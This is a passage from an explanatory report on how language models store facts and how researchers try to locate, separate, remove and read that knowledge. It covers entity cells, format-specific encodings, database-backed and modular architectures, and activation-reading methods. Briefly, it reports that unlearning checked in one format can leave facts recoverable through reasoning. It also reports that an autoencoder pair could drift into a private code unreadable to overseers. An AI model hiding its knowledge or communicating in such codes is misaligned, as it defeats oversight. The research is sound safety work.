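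About a third of the main paths in Llama and nearly four fifths of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. Hochman and colleagues also tried joining the beginning of a main path to the end of a backup path. At least one such combination worked for about a third of prompts in each model, so there were more routes than their search had found.

The last row of the table is also evidence against a single location. Even when the model had the finished vector for Merkel, it often failed to answer "German" if the earlier layers held information about someone else. The model must have been moving some of the necessary information from Merkel's vector to later words in the prompt before that vector was finished. So even when the model recalls a single fact, often no one vector contains all the information it needs.

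These paths describe what the layers can do when researchers interfere with them, and some details depend on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped layers copies of Merkel's own vector instead of activations about Gates, the paths stayed about as long, but the backup paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The search also takes the longest available jump each time, so it can miss other routes.

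A whole layer is also a coarse unit. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has more than 14,000 MLP neurons, and a path through five layers might depend on only a few neurons in each, so the results are compatible with entity cells. But if a backup path avoids the layer that contains an entity's cell, the cell is only one of several ways for the model to retrieve facts about that entity. The two studies don't establish whether this happens. Both included Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the clearest evidence for entity cells comes from Qwen2.5-7B, in which Hochman and colleagues did not look for paths.

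### One fact in several formats

A well-designed database gives the same answer however a user phrases the query, because every query reads the same entry. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They took 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, and tested a model on each fact in six formats: an unfinished sentence, a sentence with a blank, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a question asking which option is wrong, and a statement to mark as true or false.

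They first followed two models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, through training, which they could do because the developers had released snapshots along the way. If every format draws on one store, a model that can give a fact in one format should also be able to give it in any other format it has learned to handle:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the first snapshot at which the model reliably gives fact f in format t, and E(f, other) is the first at which it reliably gives f in any other format. E(t) is the first snapshot at which it reliably gives at least a quarter of all the facts in format t. The 7B model reached that level on multiple-choice questions after 99,000 training steps. If it could already answer an open question about the capital of France by then, it should also have been able to pick Paris from a list.

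The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test in the 7B model, and in 50.3% of cases in the 32B model. The failure rate ranged from 33.5% to 50.9% under stricter and looser definitions of "reliably".

These figures probably exaggerate how separate the formats are. A model counts as able to handle a format once it can give a quarter of the facts in it, and the inequality requires every fact it already knows from elsewhere to be available in that format by the same snapshot. A model still learning how multiple-choice questions work might fail on France for that reason alone. A fact that becomes available one snapshot late counts as a failure, just as if it had never become available.

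Some formats also require less knowledge than others. Excluding the true-or-false format, facts that a model could already produce in its own words were available on time in another format in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For facts it could pick out from a set of options, the range was only 3% to 42%. A single store with strong and weak entries would produce this pattern, just as people who recognise Canberra in a list can't always name it unprompted. It would less easily explain cases where a model could produce a fact but not recognise it.

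Elhelo and colleagues also ran a statistical test that doesn't depend on when the model learned what. They reason that if there is one store, the log-probability of a right answer should be the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. Suppose "Paris" and "Canberra" are the right answers to two open questions, with log-probabilities of −1 and −3. If multiple choice raises Paris to −0.5, it should raise Canberra to −2.5. Departures from this pattern, called interactions, accounted for about 4% of the variance early in training and 23% in the finished 7B model. In the finished model, differences between facts accounted for 35% and differences between formats for only 3%. The remaining 39% came from differences between wordings of the same question in the same format.

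The interaction was far too large to be chance, but a single store could produce some of it. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so an easier format can raise it less for a well-known fact than for an obscure one, which is enough to break the additive pattern.

### Can specific damage rule out a shared store?

The most direct evidence from Elhelo and colleagues comes from ablation, the switching off of parts of a model. For each combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, which marks some of the model's MLP neurons and attention heads. The training objective had four parts:

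loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + β × sparsity

The necessity term is low when switching off the marked parts stops the model from giving its original answer. For the sufficiency term, the researchers blank out the subject in the prompt and copy in the marked parts' activations from a normal run, which should restore the answer. The specificity term penalises a mask if either intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format. The sparsity term, weighted by β, keeps the mask small. The researchers then tested each mask on wordings they had not used to train it.

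For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the marked parts cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. When the subject was blanked out, copying in the activations restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. Elhelo and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-27B.

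At first, they did not allow masks for the same fact to overlap. When they dropped this rule, two masks for the same fact in different formats still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons. Random sets of neurons from the same layers shared 0.4%, so the masks may have a small common core.

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode a fact separately for different formats. They argue that if models had a shared store and a separate circuit to read it out in each format, damaging the store would harm a fact in every format, and damaging a circuit would harm every fact in that circuit's format. Their masks had neither effect.

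That argument rules out a shared store among the parts that the masks selected, but it provides little evidence about the other parts, because training penalised any mask that impaired recall of the fact in other formats. Suppose one group of neurons supplies "Paris" whenever the model processes "France", and two small relays carry it onwards, one for open questions and one for multiple choice, with each relay serving only this fact. Switching off a relay ruins recall in one format and spares the other. Copying in that relay's activations from a normal run restores the answer, because those activations already carry "Paris". Switching off the shared group ruins recall in both formats, so the search would select the relays rather than the store.

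The researchers anticipate part of this objection and reply that a readout circuit that serves only one fact already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it readout or storage makes no difference. This reply is fair for editing or deleting the fact, because an editor would have to deal with the relays either way, but it is much less persuasive for reading what the model knows, because the shared neurons would still be one place to look.

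A better test for a shared store would reverse the objective by training masks to remove a fact in every format at once while sparing other facts, then checking whether small masks can do this. The entity cells suggest that something similar is possible for all the facts about a famous person taken together. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many sets of parts encode a given fact and concede that other parameters may contribute in ways their masks don't capture.

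Their experiments better support a narrower claim, that a fact can disappear in one format and remain in the model. They repeated the ablations while letting the model reason step by step before answering. On questions about landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, switching off a format's own parts cut direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy after reasoning fell by only 12% to 30%. They then switched off the parts for a different format, choosing the one that did the most harm. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, while accuracy after reasoning fell by 11% to 31%. When it reasons, the model apparently retrieves the fact through encodings that it doesn't need for a direct answer.

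A developer who tries to make a model forget something dangerous and tests it only with direct questions in one format could therefore miss that the model can still work out the answer. The experiments covered only facts that the models could give reliably in every format, so the results may not hold for less familiar facts.

### Are the pieces at least legible?

A fact spread over many neurons might still be readable if each neuron has a clear meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argued that neurons are far more legible than most researchers believe. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, and only about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough indication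 because it depends on where one sets the thresholds and what counts as one job.

The essay's disagreement with superposition matters more for facts than the exact percentage. Cammarata retrained an image model at many sizes and found that smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated features. In language models, the apparently unrelated things a neuron responded to usually turned out to be connected to its main concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responded weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

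If language models store facts in the same way, damage from an edit should mostly affect related facts, where people would know to check. Xodarap's worry that editing the gender of "Ben" might change who designed the Eiffel Tower would then be less serious. But the retrained models classified images, and a network has to memorise arbitrary facts, such as which athlete plays which sport, because it can't work them out from general patterns.

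In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied facts directly, looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be read.

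One of their examples shows how little a single neuron may reveal. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easy to read, but a reader needs the other neurons involved to tell which of the two facts the model is retrieving.

A model may use a great many neurons for each token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that relatively few account for most of the computation on any one token. It also found that people can describe and predict what neurons do. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critic on LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), objected that the sparsity figures came from a single model. The critic tested 23 models, measuring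 how many of a model's strongest neurons must stay on for each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This measurement covers prediction in general, and recalling one fact may take far fewer neurons. It is compatible with the finding that most neurons have a clear meaning, but it suggests that reading a large model neuron by neuron would be a lot of work, even with an accurate label for each one. Clear meanings also would not make the facts separable, because the same neuron can still contribute to many facts and to ordinary language use.

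### A fact, an entity and everything the model knows

How separable a model's knowledge looks depends on how much of it researchers try to separate. They can disable a model's answer about a single fact in one format with almost no effect on closely related answers. They have not shown that they can remove the fact itself, which the model may still produce in other formats, through step-by-step reasoning, through a backup path or when the question is reversed. Elhelo and colleagues checked for side effects only on the same fact in other formats and on other facts with the same relation. Disabling a fully separable part would also have to leave arithmetic, translation and everything else the model does unaffected.

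Famous entities currently look easier to separate from the rest of the model than individual facts do. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing one neuron can often block or restore the model's recall about a person or place, with little effect on control entities. But the neuron controls access to the facts rather than storing them, and the method works much less reliably in other model families.

Researchers have found nothing comparable for the whole body of a model's knowledge. Collecting all the entity cells would produce an index of names without the facts. The layers on the path to one fact also serve other facts, and Hochman and colleagues found that different relations use different combinations of layers, so there is no obvious place to divide them. Collecting masks would produce a separate set of neurons for every fact in every format. Elhelo and colleagues report about five hours of GPU time per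 fact, so a million facts would take roughly 570 years on one GPU. Each mask also requires someone to write down the fact first, so the method could not reveal a fact that nobody had thought to ask about.

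## Can a model be built with its knowledge in a separate part?

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting text, not for keeping facts separate from grammar or arithmetic. Anyone who wants a separate fact store may therefore have to build one into the model. Adding a component called a "knowledge base" and letting training fill it does very little on its own to separate the facts.

Guo and Chen (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers*, give the mathematics of such a component. Their design replaces each MLP layer with a lookup in a table E that all the layers share. For the vector x at one token position, and leaving out a scaling factor, the layer computes

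output = f(xQ(EK)ᵀ + t) EV + b

Here Q, K and V are matrices that the layer learns, t sets a threshold for each entry in the table, b is a constant vector, and f turns negative numbers into zero. After training, E is as fixed as the other weights, so Q(EK)ᵀ multiplies out to a single matrix W₁, and EV to a single matrix W₂:

output = f(xW₁ + t) W₂ + b

This is an ordinary MLP layer. Guo and Chen expect the two designs to perform identically, and see this as support for the view that MLP layers act as memories. The equivalence also means the entries of E may be no easier to read than neurons. Developers who want a separate store have to control which facts training puts in it and keep those facts out of the rest of the network.

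### Moving facts into a database

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) does this by editing the training text. The resulting model is called a large memory language model, or LMLM ("limited" instead of "large" in another version of the paper).

Before training, a second language model, the annotator, finds facts in the text and records them in a database. For the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", it records the date under Napoleon and birth date, then inserts a lookup just before the date in the text. The text now contains a query for Napoleon's birth date, the returned value and the original date, in that order. The annotator learned to do this from 1,000 documents that GPT-4o had marked up. It extracted 54.6 million facts from about three billion tokens of Wikipedia.

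The LMLM is then trained to predict the edited text. Normally, every token counts towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the weights. Zhao and colleagues leave out the returned value, so training doesn't correct the model for failing to predict Napoleon's birthday from his name. The date that follows the lookup does count, but the model can copy it from the returned value. The model mainly has to learn when it needs a fact and how to ask for it.

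When a user later asks about Napoleon, the model writes the query itself. Software then finds the most similar entry in the database, pastes its value into the text and lets the model continue.

Zhao and colleagues compared a 382-million-parameter LMLM with a standard model of the same size trained on the same text, and with Llama2-7B, which is about 18 times as large. In one test, the models wrote short biographies and were scored on the share of their claims that a trusted source supported. In the other, they had to supply a missing word, and an answer counted as correct if the word was among the first five they produced.

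| | Supported claims in biographies | Missing word supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 382M | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM, 382M | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same LMLM with its database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The small model, which has 382 million parameters not counting its database, came close to Llama2-7B. It did less well on a stricter version of the missing-word test, which accepts only the model's first token. It scored 34.6% on that version, compared with 44.4% for Llama2-7B and 34.5% for the standard model.

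The third row shows how much the weights still hold. Comparing it with the standard model's scores is a better way to judge leakage than the drop without the database, which Zhao and colleagues emphasise. With its database off, the LMLM still supplied about three quarters as many missing words as the standard model, which had learned all its facts in the usual way. Some of these were probably guesses. One test item describes Jaideep Sahni as "an Indian" followed by a blank, and a model that had never heard of him might well try "actor". The two models scored about the same on the biographies, though scores this low may also be mostly guesswork.

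Facts can get into the weights because the model learns as usual from anything the annotator misses, and the annotator looks only for facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

The method worked better when they could be sure the model had no other source for the facts. They used 200 invented authors from a benchmark for unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model. A model trained with the usual loss soon learned to predict the facts about these authors, but one trained with the returned values left out of the loss stayed bad at predicting them. They could then make a model forget some of the authors by deleting their database entries. A statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model that had never seen those authors, and its other abilities did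 not suffer.

### Training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, go further by hiding names from the model. Software replaces each name in the training text with a placeholder, so "Barack Obama was born in" might become "PERSON74 was born in". The placeholder stays the same throughout a document but changes between documents. The model can still learn how sentences about births work, but it seldom sees a name together with a birthplace. When a user asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and any supporting documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

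The researchers trained pairs of models with up to three billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. On a test of factual statements without any supporting documents, the largest standard model scored 40.3% and its knowledgeless counterpart 3.8%. The knowledgeless model's weights seem to lack most of these facts. Replacing names in the test with placeholders such as PERSON74 would also lower the score, but a smaller knowledgeless model averaged the same 2.9% on two such tests when the researchers left the real names in.

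When the models had a relevant passage to read, the knowledgeless ones did slightly better than the standard ones. They also made fewer unsupported claims when they could use a search tool. On one set of questions, 13.2% of their answers contained such claims, compared with 21.5% for the standard models. A standard model with a search tool still has facts stored in its weights, and it may rely on them even when the documents disagree.

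Some knowledge still gets through. The software misses an estimated 10% to 13% of names. It doesn't change dates, numbers or pronouns, and pronouns can reveal someone's gender. A description can also identify a person without a name, as in "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country". Cohen and colleagues trained probes to identify entities from the models' activations. The probes were right 52.1% of the time on the knowledgeless models and 78.4% on the standard ones. Recognising an entity from its context requires much less than knowing its birthplace or employer, so these scores don't mean that the knowledgeless models retain two thirds of the facts.

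A model easily picks up facts if its training text is only partly anonymised. In one series of experiments, a standard model's average score without supporting documents was 34.1%. Hiding half of the detected names lowered the score only to 20.9%, and hiding three quarters lowered it to 9.0%. Facts are also hard to remove after a model has learned them. Continuing a standard model's training on anonymised text lowered its score only to 28.5%.

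A knowledgeless model has no fact store to inspect, because its facts about named things come from the documents the user supplies. Its weights still contain general knowledge, such as how physical objects behave, which the method is not designed to move elsewhere.

### Lookup tables inside the network

A database outside the network limits the model to facts that someone has extracted. Other designs put a very large table inside the network, and training determines what the table stores.

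*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta, 2024) replaced up to three of a model's MLP layers with such a table. Like an MLP neuron, each entry has a key and a value. At each token position, the layer turns the residual-stream vector into a query, finds the few keys most similar to it, and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Comparing the query with every key, as an MLP layer does, would be too slow for a table with millions of entries.

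The memory layers avoid this with a method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The layer stores two lists of half-keys, and a full key is any half-key from the first list joined to any from the second. With 1,024 half-keys in each list, there are over a million full keys. The layer splits the query in two and compares each half with one list, which takes 2,048 short comparisons. Suppose it has to find the two best entries. If the top two scores are 5 and 4 in the first list and 3 and 1 in the second, the four possible sums are 8, 6, 7 and 5, and the layer picks the entries with 8 and 7. No other pairing can score higher, because every other half-key scored lower than the top two in its list.

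A table of this kind with 64 million entries raised the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 7.8% to 20.8% on one set of factual questions. Llama2-7B, trained with ten times as much computation, scored 25.1%. Berges and colleagues describe their evidence as high-level and did not examine what individual entries mean. The training does not prevent the remaining MLP layers from storing facts too, or the table from storing other things. More room for facts can raise a model's accuracy on factual questions wherever in the model those facts are stored.

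Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed with Peking University, selects its entries in a way that people can follow. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep the network from repeating work on familiar phrases. In an ordinary model, the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents a country in the first few layers, a royal title by the fourth and Diana only by the sixth.

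Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text at each position and applies a hash function, a fixed formula that converts them into row numbers in several tables. It joins the vectors in those rows into one vector e. It then calculates a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the result to use:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the current residual-stream vector, k is a transformed version of e, d is the length of these vectors, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The model first rescales h and k to a standard size. If the retrieved entry doesn't fit the context, the gate should be close to 0. The module multiplies another transformed version of e by the gate, processes the result together with its neighbours, and adds the output to the residual stream.

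Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters, of which 5.7 billion belonged to Engram. When they switched Engram off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

This is striking evidence that one part of a large model can matter far more for facts than for reading. However, the model had always relied on Engram from its second layer onwards, so switching it off could also make facts stored elsewhere inaccessible. Engram, like the entity cells in ordinary models, may largely help the network recognise names. Cheng and colleagues found that at the ends of names, the vectors in layer 5 of their model most resembled those in about layer 12 of a comparable model without Engram. They focused on factual knowledge and reading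 because the results for more complex tasks were noisy, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model can still reason with Engram switched off.

A reader can calculate which rows belong to "Alexander the Great", but the rows contain vectors rather than statements about Alexander. Engram works with roughly 100,000 distinct tokens, which could form about a quadrillion three-token sequences, so different phrases have to share rows. Using several tables makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows, but a row doesn't record which phrases shaped it. The gates give some indication of what the model recognises, and many of them open at the end of a famous name or a stock phrase. But the model computes eight gates for each token, and the researchers displayed the ones that best matched such patterns because some of the others had no clear meaning.

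### Modules that developers can switch off

Developers sometimes need to remove a model's knowledge but not to read it. A company might want to offer a model's virology knowledge only to a vetted laboratory. It could train another model without virology papers, a method called data filtering, but every combination of topics would need its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces all the combinations in one run.

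After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight to predict that text better. Gradient routing controls which weights change. GRAM builds on work by Cloud and colleagues, who introduced gradient routing in 2024, on work by Shilov and colleagues in 2025, and on DEMix, a 2022 design that gives each subject its own module. DEMix has no shared core, so every module has to learn basic language for itself. DEMix also performs poorly when some subjects have little data.

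GRAM adds a few small modules to each MLP layer, one for each restricted topic. In the main experiment, training treated the text as follows:

| Training text | Parts that help predict it | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Shared network, plus one random module a fifth of the time | Every part in use |
| Virology papers | Shared network and virology module | Virology module every time, shared network half the time |

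A developer removes the model's knowledge of virology by deleting the virology module. Letting the shared network learn from some of the virology papers improves the model's virology but makes that knowledge harder to remove. Using a random module on some general text trains the shared network to work whether or not the modules are on.

Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. A score of 0.6 on a topic means the model predicts text about it as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even a model that has never seen the topic scores well above zero, because general knowledge of language helps it predict the text.

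They first trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. It scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with that module on. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines with that module off, slightly below the 0.65 scored by a model that had never seen such stories. The method still worked with 20 separate topics.

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module worked about as well as training without the data, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small adapter for each subject, did about as well. But unlike the GRAM modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on.

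The researchers then tried to restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from the missing subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering. An unlearning method that suppresses knowledge after training mostly failed, as the model quickly recovered the knowledge. Half a million tokens is little data for an attacker, and with much more, even a filtered model would partly recover.

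In tests on models from 50 million to five billion parameters, removal became more effective as the models got larger, compared with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues add in a blog post that the larger models still did better on the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes because they trained only one model of each type there.

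GRAM has its clearest advantage when many documents have no label. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and let the shared network and all the modules learn from those documents. With its modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects. Data filtering scored 0.85, because its training data still included unlabelled virology papers. The researchers think that a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from further virology papers, even unlabelled ones. However, they removed the labels at random, while in practice unusual documents are more likely to lack labels.

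They have not tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could spread restricted knowledge back into the shared network. They also measured how well the models predict text, which is only an indirect guide to what the models could help someone do.

GRAM also separates subjects rather than facts. The virology module learns vocabulary and ways of reasoning along with facts about viruses, while the shared network keeps all the facts it learns from general text. A single module holding every fact would be much harder to train, since nearly every document mixes facts with ordinary language. Roland and colleagues mention parallel work by Ghosal and colleagues that comes closer by directing many individual facts into parts that developers can later remove, though that work has so far used only one size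 of model.

### Deleting a part and reading it

In the 800-million-parameter model, the virology module has about 49 million numbers. Deleting it shows that the model's knowledge of virology depends on it, but doesn't reveal any facts about viruses. Comparing predictions with and without the module gives a rough idea of its contents. Roland and colleagues found that removing it raised the loss mainly on a small number of specialised words. But someone has to supply the text for this comparison.

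An LMLM's database is easy to read, and its record of lookups would help auditors catch false answers. If the model looked up the Eiffel Tower's city, received "Paris" and then wrote "Rome", an auditor would know it had the right answer available. If it wrote "Rome" without a lookup, the auditor would learn much less, because the answer could have come from the weights, the conversation or a guess.

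The database also describes the training text more directly than the model. The annotator compiled it from Wikipedia before the LMLM existed, so it may include entries the model never looks up and may omit facts that leaked into the weights. Zhao and colleagues can remove an entry with certainty, but they have no equally simple way to list the facts stored in the weights.

### Cost and current use

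Some of these designs are already efficient enough to use. Cheng and colleagues kept an Engram table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, which slowed text generation by less than 3%. GRAM needs no more training computation than an ordinary model and adds at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP layers, but Roland and colleagues expect it to make production systems considerably more complicated. Memory layers also need substantial engineering to run efficiently. An LMLM needs an annotated training corpus and has to process extra tokens for every lookup. The largest LMLM that Zhao and colleagues pretrained had 382 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the approach would work in a large general-purpose model.

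At least one large commercial model, DeepSeek's 552-billion-parameter V4.1 Flash, contains a separate memory called Engram, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, a Chinese-language article from September 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, reports that the model hallucinates, or makes things up, more than its proprietary rivals. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not applied it to its production models.

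DeepSeek designed Engram to make models more efficient, and its entries were not designed for people to read. An auditor of V4.1 Flash would know where one of its memories is and which rows it looks up for a given phrase, but would still need a way to translate the vectors in those rows into facts.

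## How can stored knowledge be turned into something a person can read?

The rows of an Engram table are weights, like everything else a model has stored, but almost every working method for reading a model starts from activations. When a model processes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the vector at "Merkel" halfway through the layers is a list of a few thousand numbers that holds much of what the model has retrieved about her. Later layers must extract "German" from it, so the model already has a way to turn such vectors into words, and researchers can use the same process to read them.

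Weights are hard to read directly because a weight matrix's effect depends on its input, and a single row rarely means much alone. When Geva and colleagues translated the stored values of MLP neurons directly into next-word predictions, most of the values had no obvious interpretation.

Goodfire is among those trying to read models' weights, using a method called parameter decomposition. The method splits a model's weights into components, only a few of which should be needed for any given text. Researchers should then be able to switch off any combination of the others without changing the output. Earlier work of this kind found induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a transformer trained on a toy task. This falls far short of reading out a stored fact, such as one about Merkel. Researchers also have to run the model on texts to find out which components each text needs.

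Reading a model's activations is easier than reading its weights, but it reveals only the knowledge that the current text activates. Methods for reading activations differ in how much they assume about the way that knowledge is encoded.

### The logit lens

The simplest method assumes that the middle layers already represent things in the same way as the last one. It takes the residual-stream vector x from any layer and applies the model's final step to it early:

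scores = U · norm(x)

Here U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token, and norm is the usual rescaling. The output is a ranked list of tokens. At "Merkel", the list might include "Chancellor", "German" and "Berlin". Geva and colleagues got their list of words for Joe Montana this way.

The assumption holds better in late layers than in early ones, where the lists are mostly noise. The last layers have a different problem, because the vector at "Merkel" there mainly predicts the next word, "is". Even a good list contains only separate words, so "German" could be Merkel's nationality, her language or just a word that often appears near her name.

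A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer and miss the intermediate steps, which an auditor usually wants to see.

### A linear decoder for one relation

A reading can include the relation if researchers choose it beforehand. They look for a matrix W and a vector b such that

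o ≈ W s + b

where s is the vector at the subject, "Merkel", and o is the vector from which the model produces the object, "German". The layers between s and o compute a complicated function, but close to any one point a smooth function is nearly linear. Its slope there, which for vectors is a matrix called the Jacobian, supplies W. With single numbers in place of vectors, if the function equals 5 at s = 2 and has slope 3 there, then o ≈ 5 + 3(s − 2), so W is 3 and b is −1.

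*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Hernandez and colleagues derived such maps for individual relations. Their map for "plays instrument" produces "trumpet" from the vector for Miles Davis. A map for "mother tongue" would give the complete fact (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German).

But the map returns something for every vector. The "plays instrument" map will rank some word first for Merkel's vector, whether or not the model has any information about her musical abilities. The linear approximation is also poor for some relations, so a wrong object may come from an error in the decoder rather than in the model.

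### Making the model describe the vector

Another approach uses the model itself to translate its vectors into words, without relying on a fixed relation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the vector for a subject such as "Alexander the Great" into a separate run of the model, with a prompt that asked for a description of whatever was at that position. In *Unveiling LLMs*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024) extended this from single subjects to whole sentences and presented the results as a knowledge graph that changes from layer to layer. They used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

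1. The model reads a claim, such as "Edgar Allan Poe wrote Hamlet", judges whether it is true and lists facts that support the verdict. The researchers save the vectors from every layer.
2. For one layer, they add up the vectors at the last tokens of the claim's nouns and verbs. This gives a single vector that summarises the claim.
3. They run the model on a second prompt, which has similar instructions and a few solved examples but has the letter "x" in place of a claim. They replace the initial vector at "x" with the summary and let the model write a verdict and a list of facts.
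4. They turn the facts into triples, such as (Hamlet, author, William Shakespeare), and draw them as a graph. Repeating the last three steps for each layer gives the sequence of graphs.

In the lower layers, the graphs mostly contained information about individual words, while facts relevant to the claim appeared in higher layers. The output is close to what a readable fact store would need, because it consists of explicit triples that nobody had to specify in advance.

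However, the summary passes through all of the model's layers again in the second run. If the vector from layer 3 contains little more than Merkel's name, the second run can retrieve her mother tongue and output it. The graph for layer 3 would then include a fact that the first run had not yet retrieved at that layer.

The readings also often differed from the model's own verdict. Bronzini and colleagues tested 1,000 general claims and 400 about climate change. In the second run, 54% of the model's layers produced the same verdict for general claims it had classified as true, but only 14% did for those it had classified as false. The figures for climate claims were similar.

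### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It approximates the vector as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and each fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all directions on any one text. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the approximation accurate while keeping the nonzero strengths few or small. Since there can be far more directions than dimensions, this is a way to separate features in superposition without anyone choosing the concepts first.

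The directions come without labels, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a direction most and guess what they have in common. A dictionary can have millions of directions, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* has language models write the labels and score them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write a label from the direction alone, without any example texts.

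For Merkel, the output might be "German politicians" at strength 8, "heads of government" at 6 and "end of a surname" at 3. A person reading this list of topics has to guess the fact that connects them. The labels can be too broad or too narrow, and a concept rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no entry.

### Natural language autoencoders

Tokens and dictionary entries both come from fixed vocabularies. In May 2026, Anthropic released a method that instead describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two altered copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

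The verbaliser turns an activation into text. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and insert the activation, suitably scaled, in place of one token's initial vector. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only this text and must reproduce the original activation. It consists of the model's lower layers, up to the one that supplied the activation, followed by a linear map with an offset. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the map is needed because the reconstructor's own state comes from reading a description inside a prompt rather than the original text.

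Training tries to make the round trip accurate:

loss = average of ‖x − R(z)‖²

Here x is the original activation, z is one of the verbaliser's descriptions of it, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement because its output is discrete words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

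Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained. They divide the loss by the average squared distance of activations from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give a score of 0.

This objective doesn't require the verbaliser's text to be true, or even in English, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that only they can use. To start them off in plain language, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. They trained both copies on these summaries, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training. In early experiments without this step, the text in some runs became gibberish while the scores rose. During the main training,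 a penalty also keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

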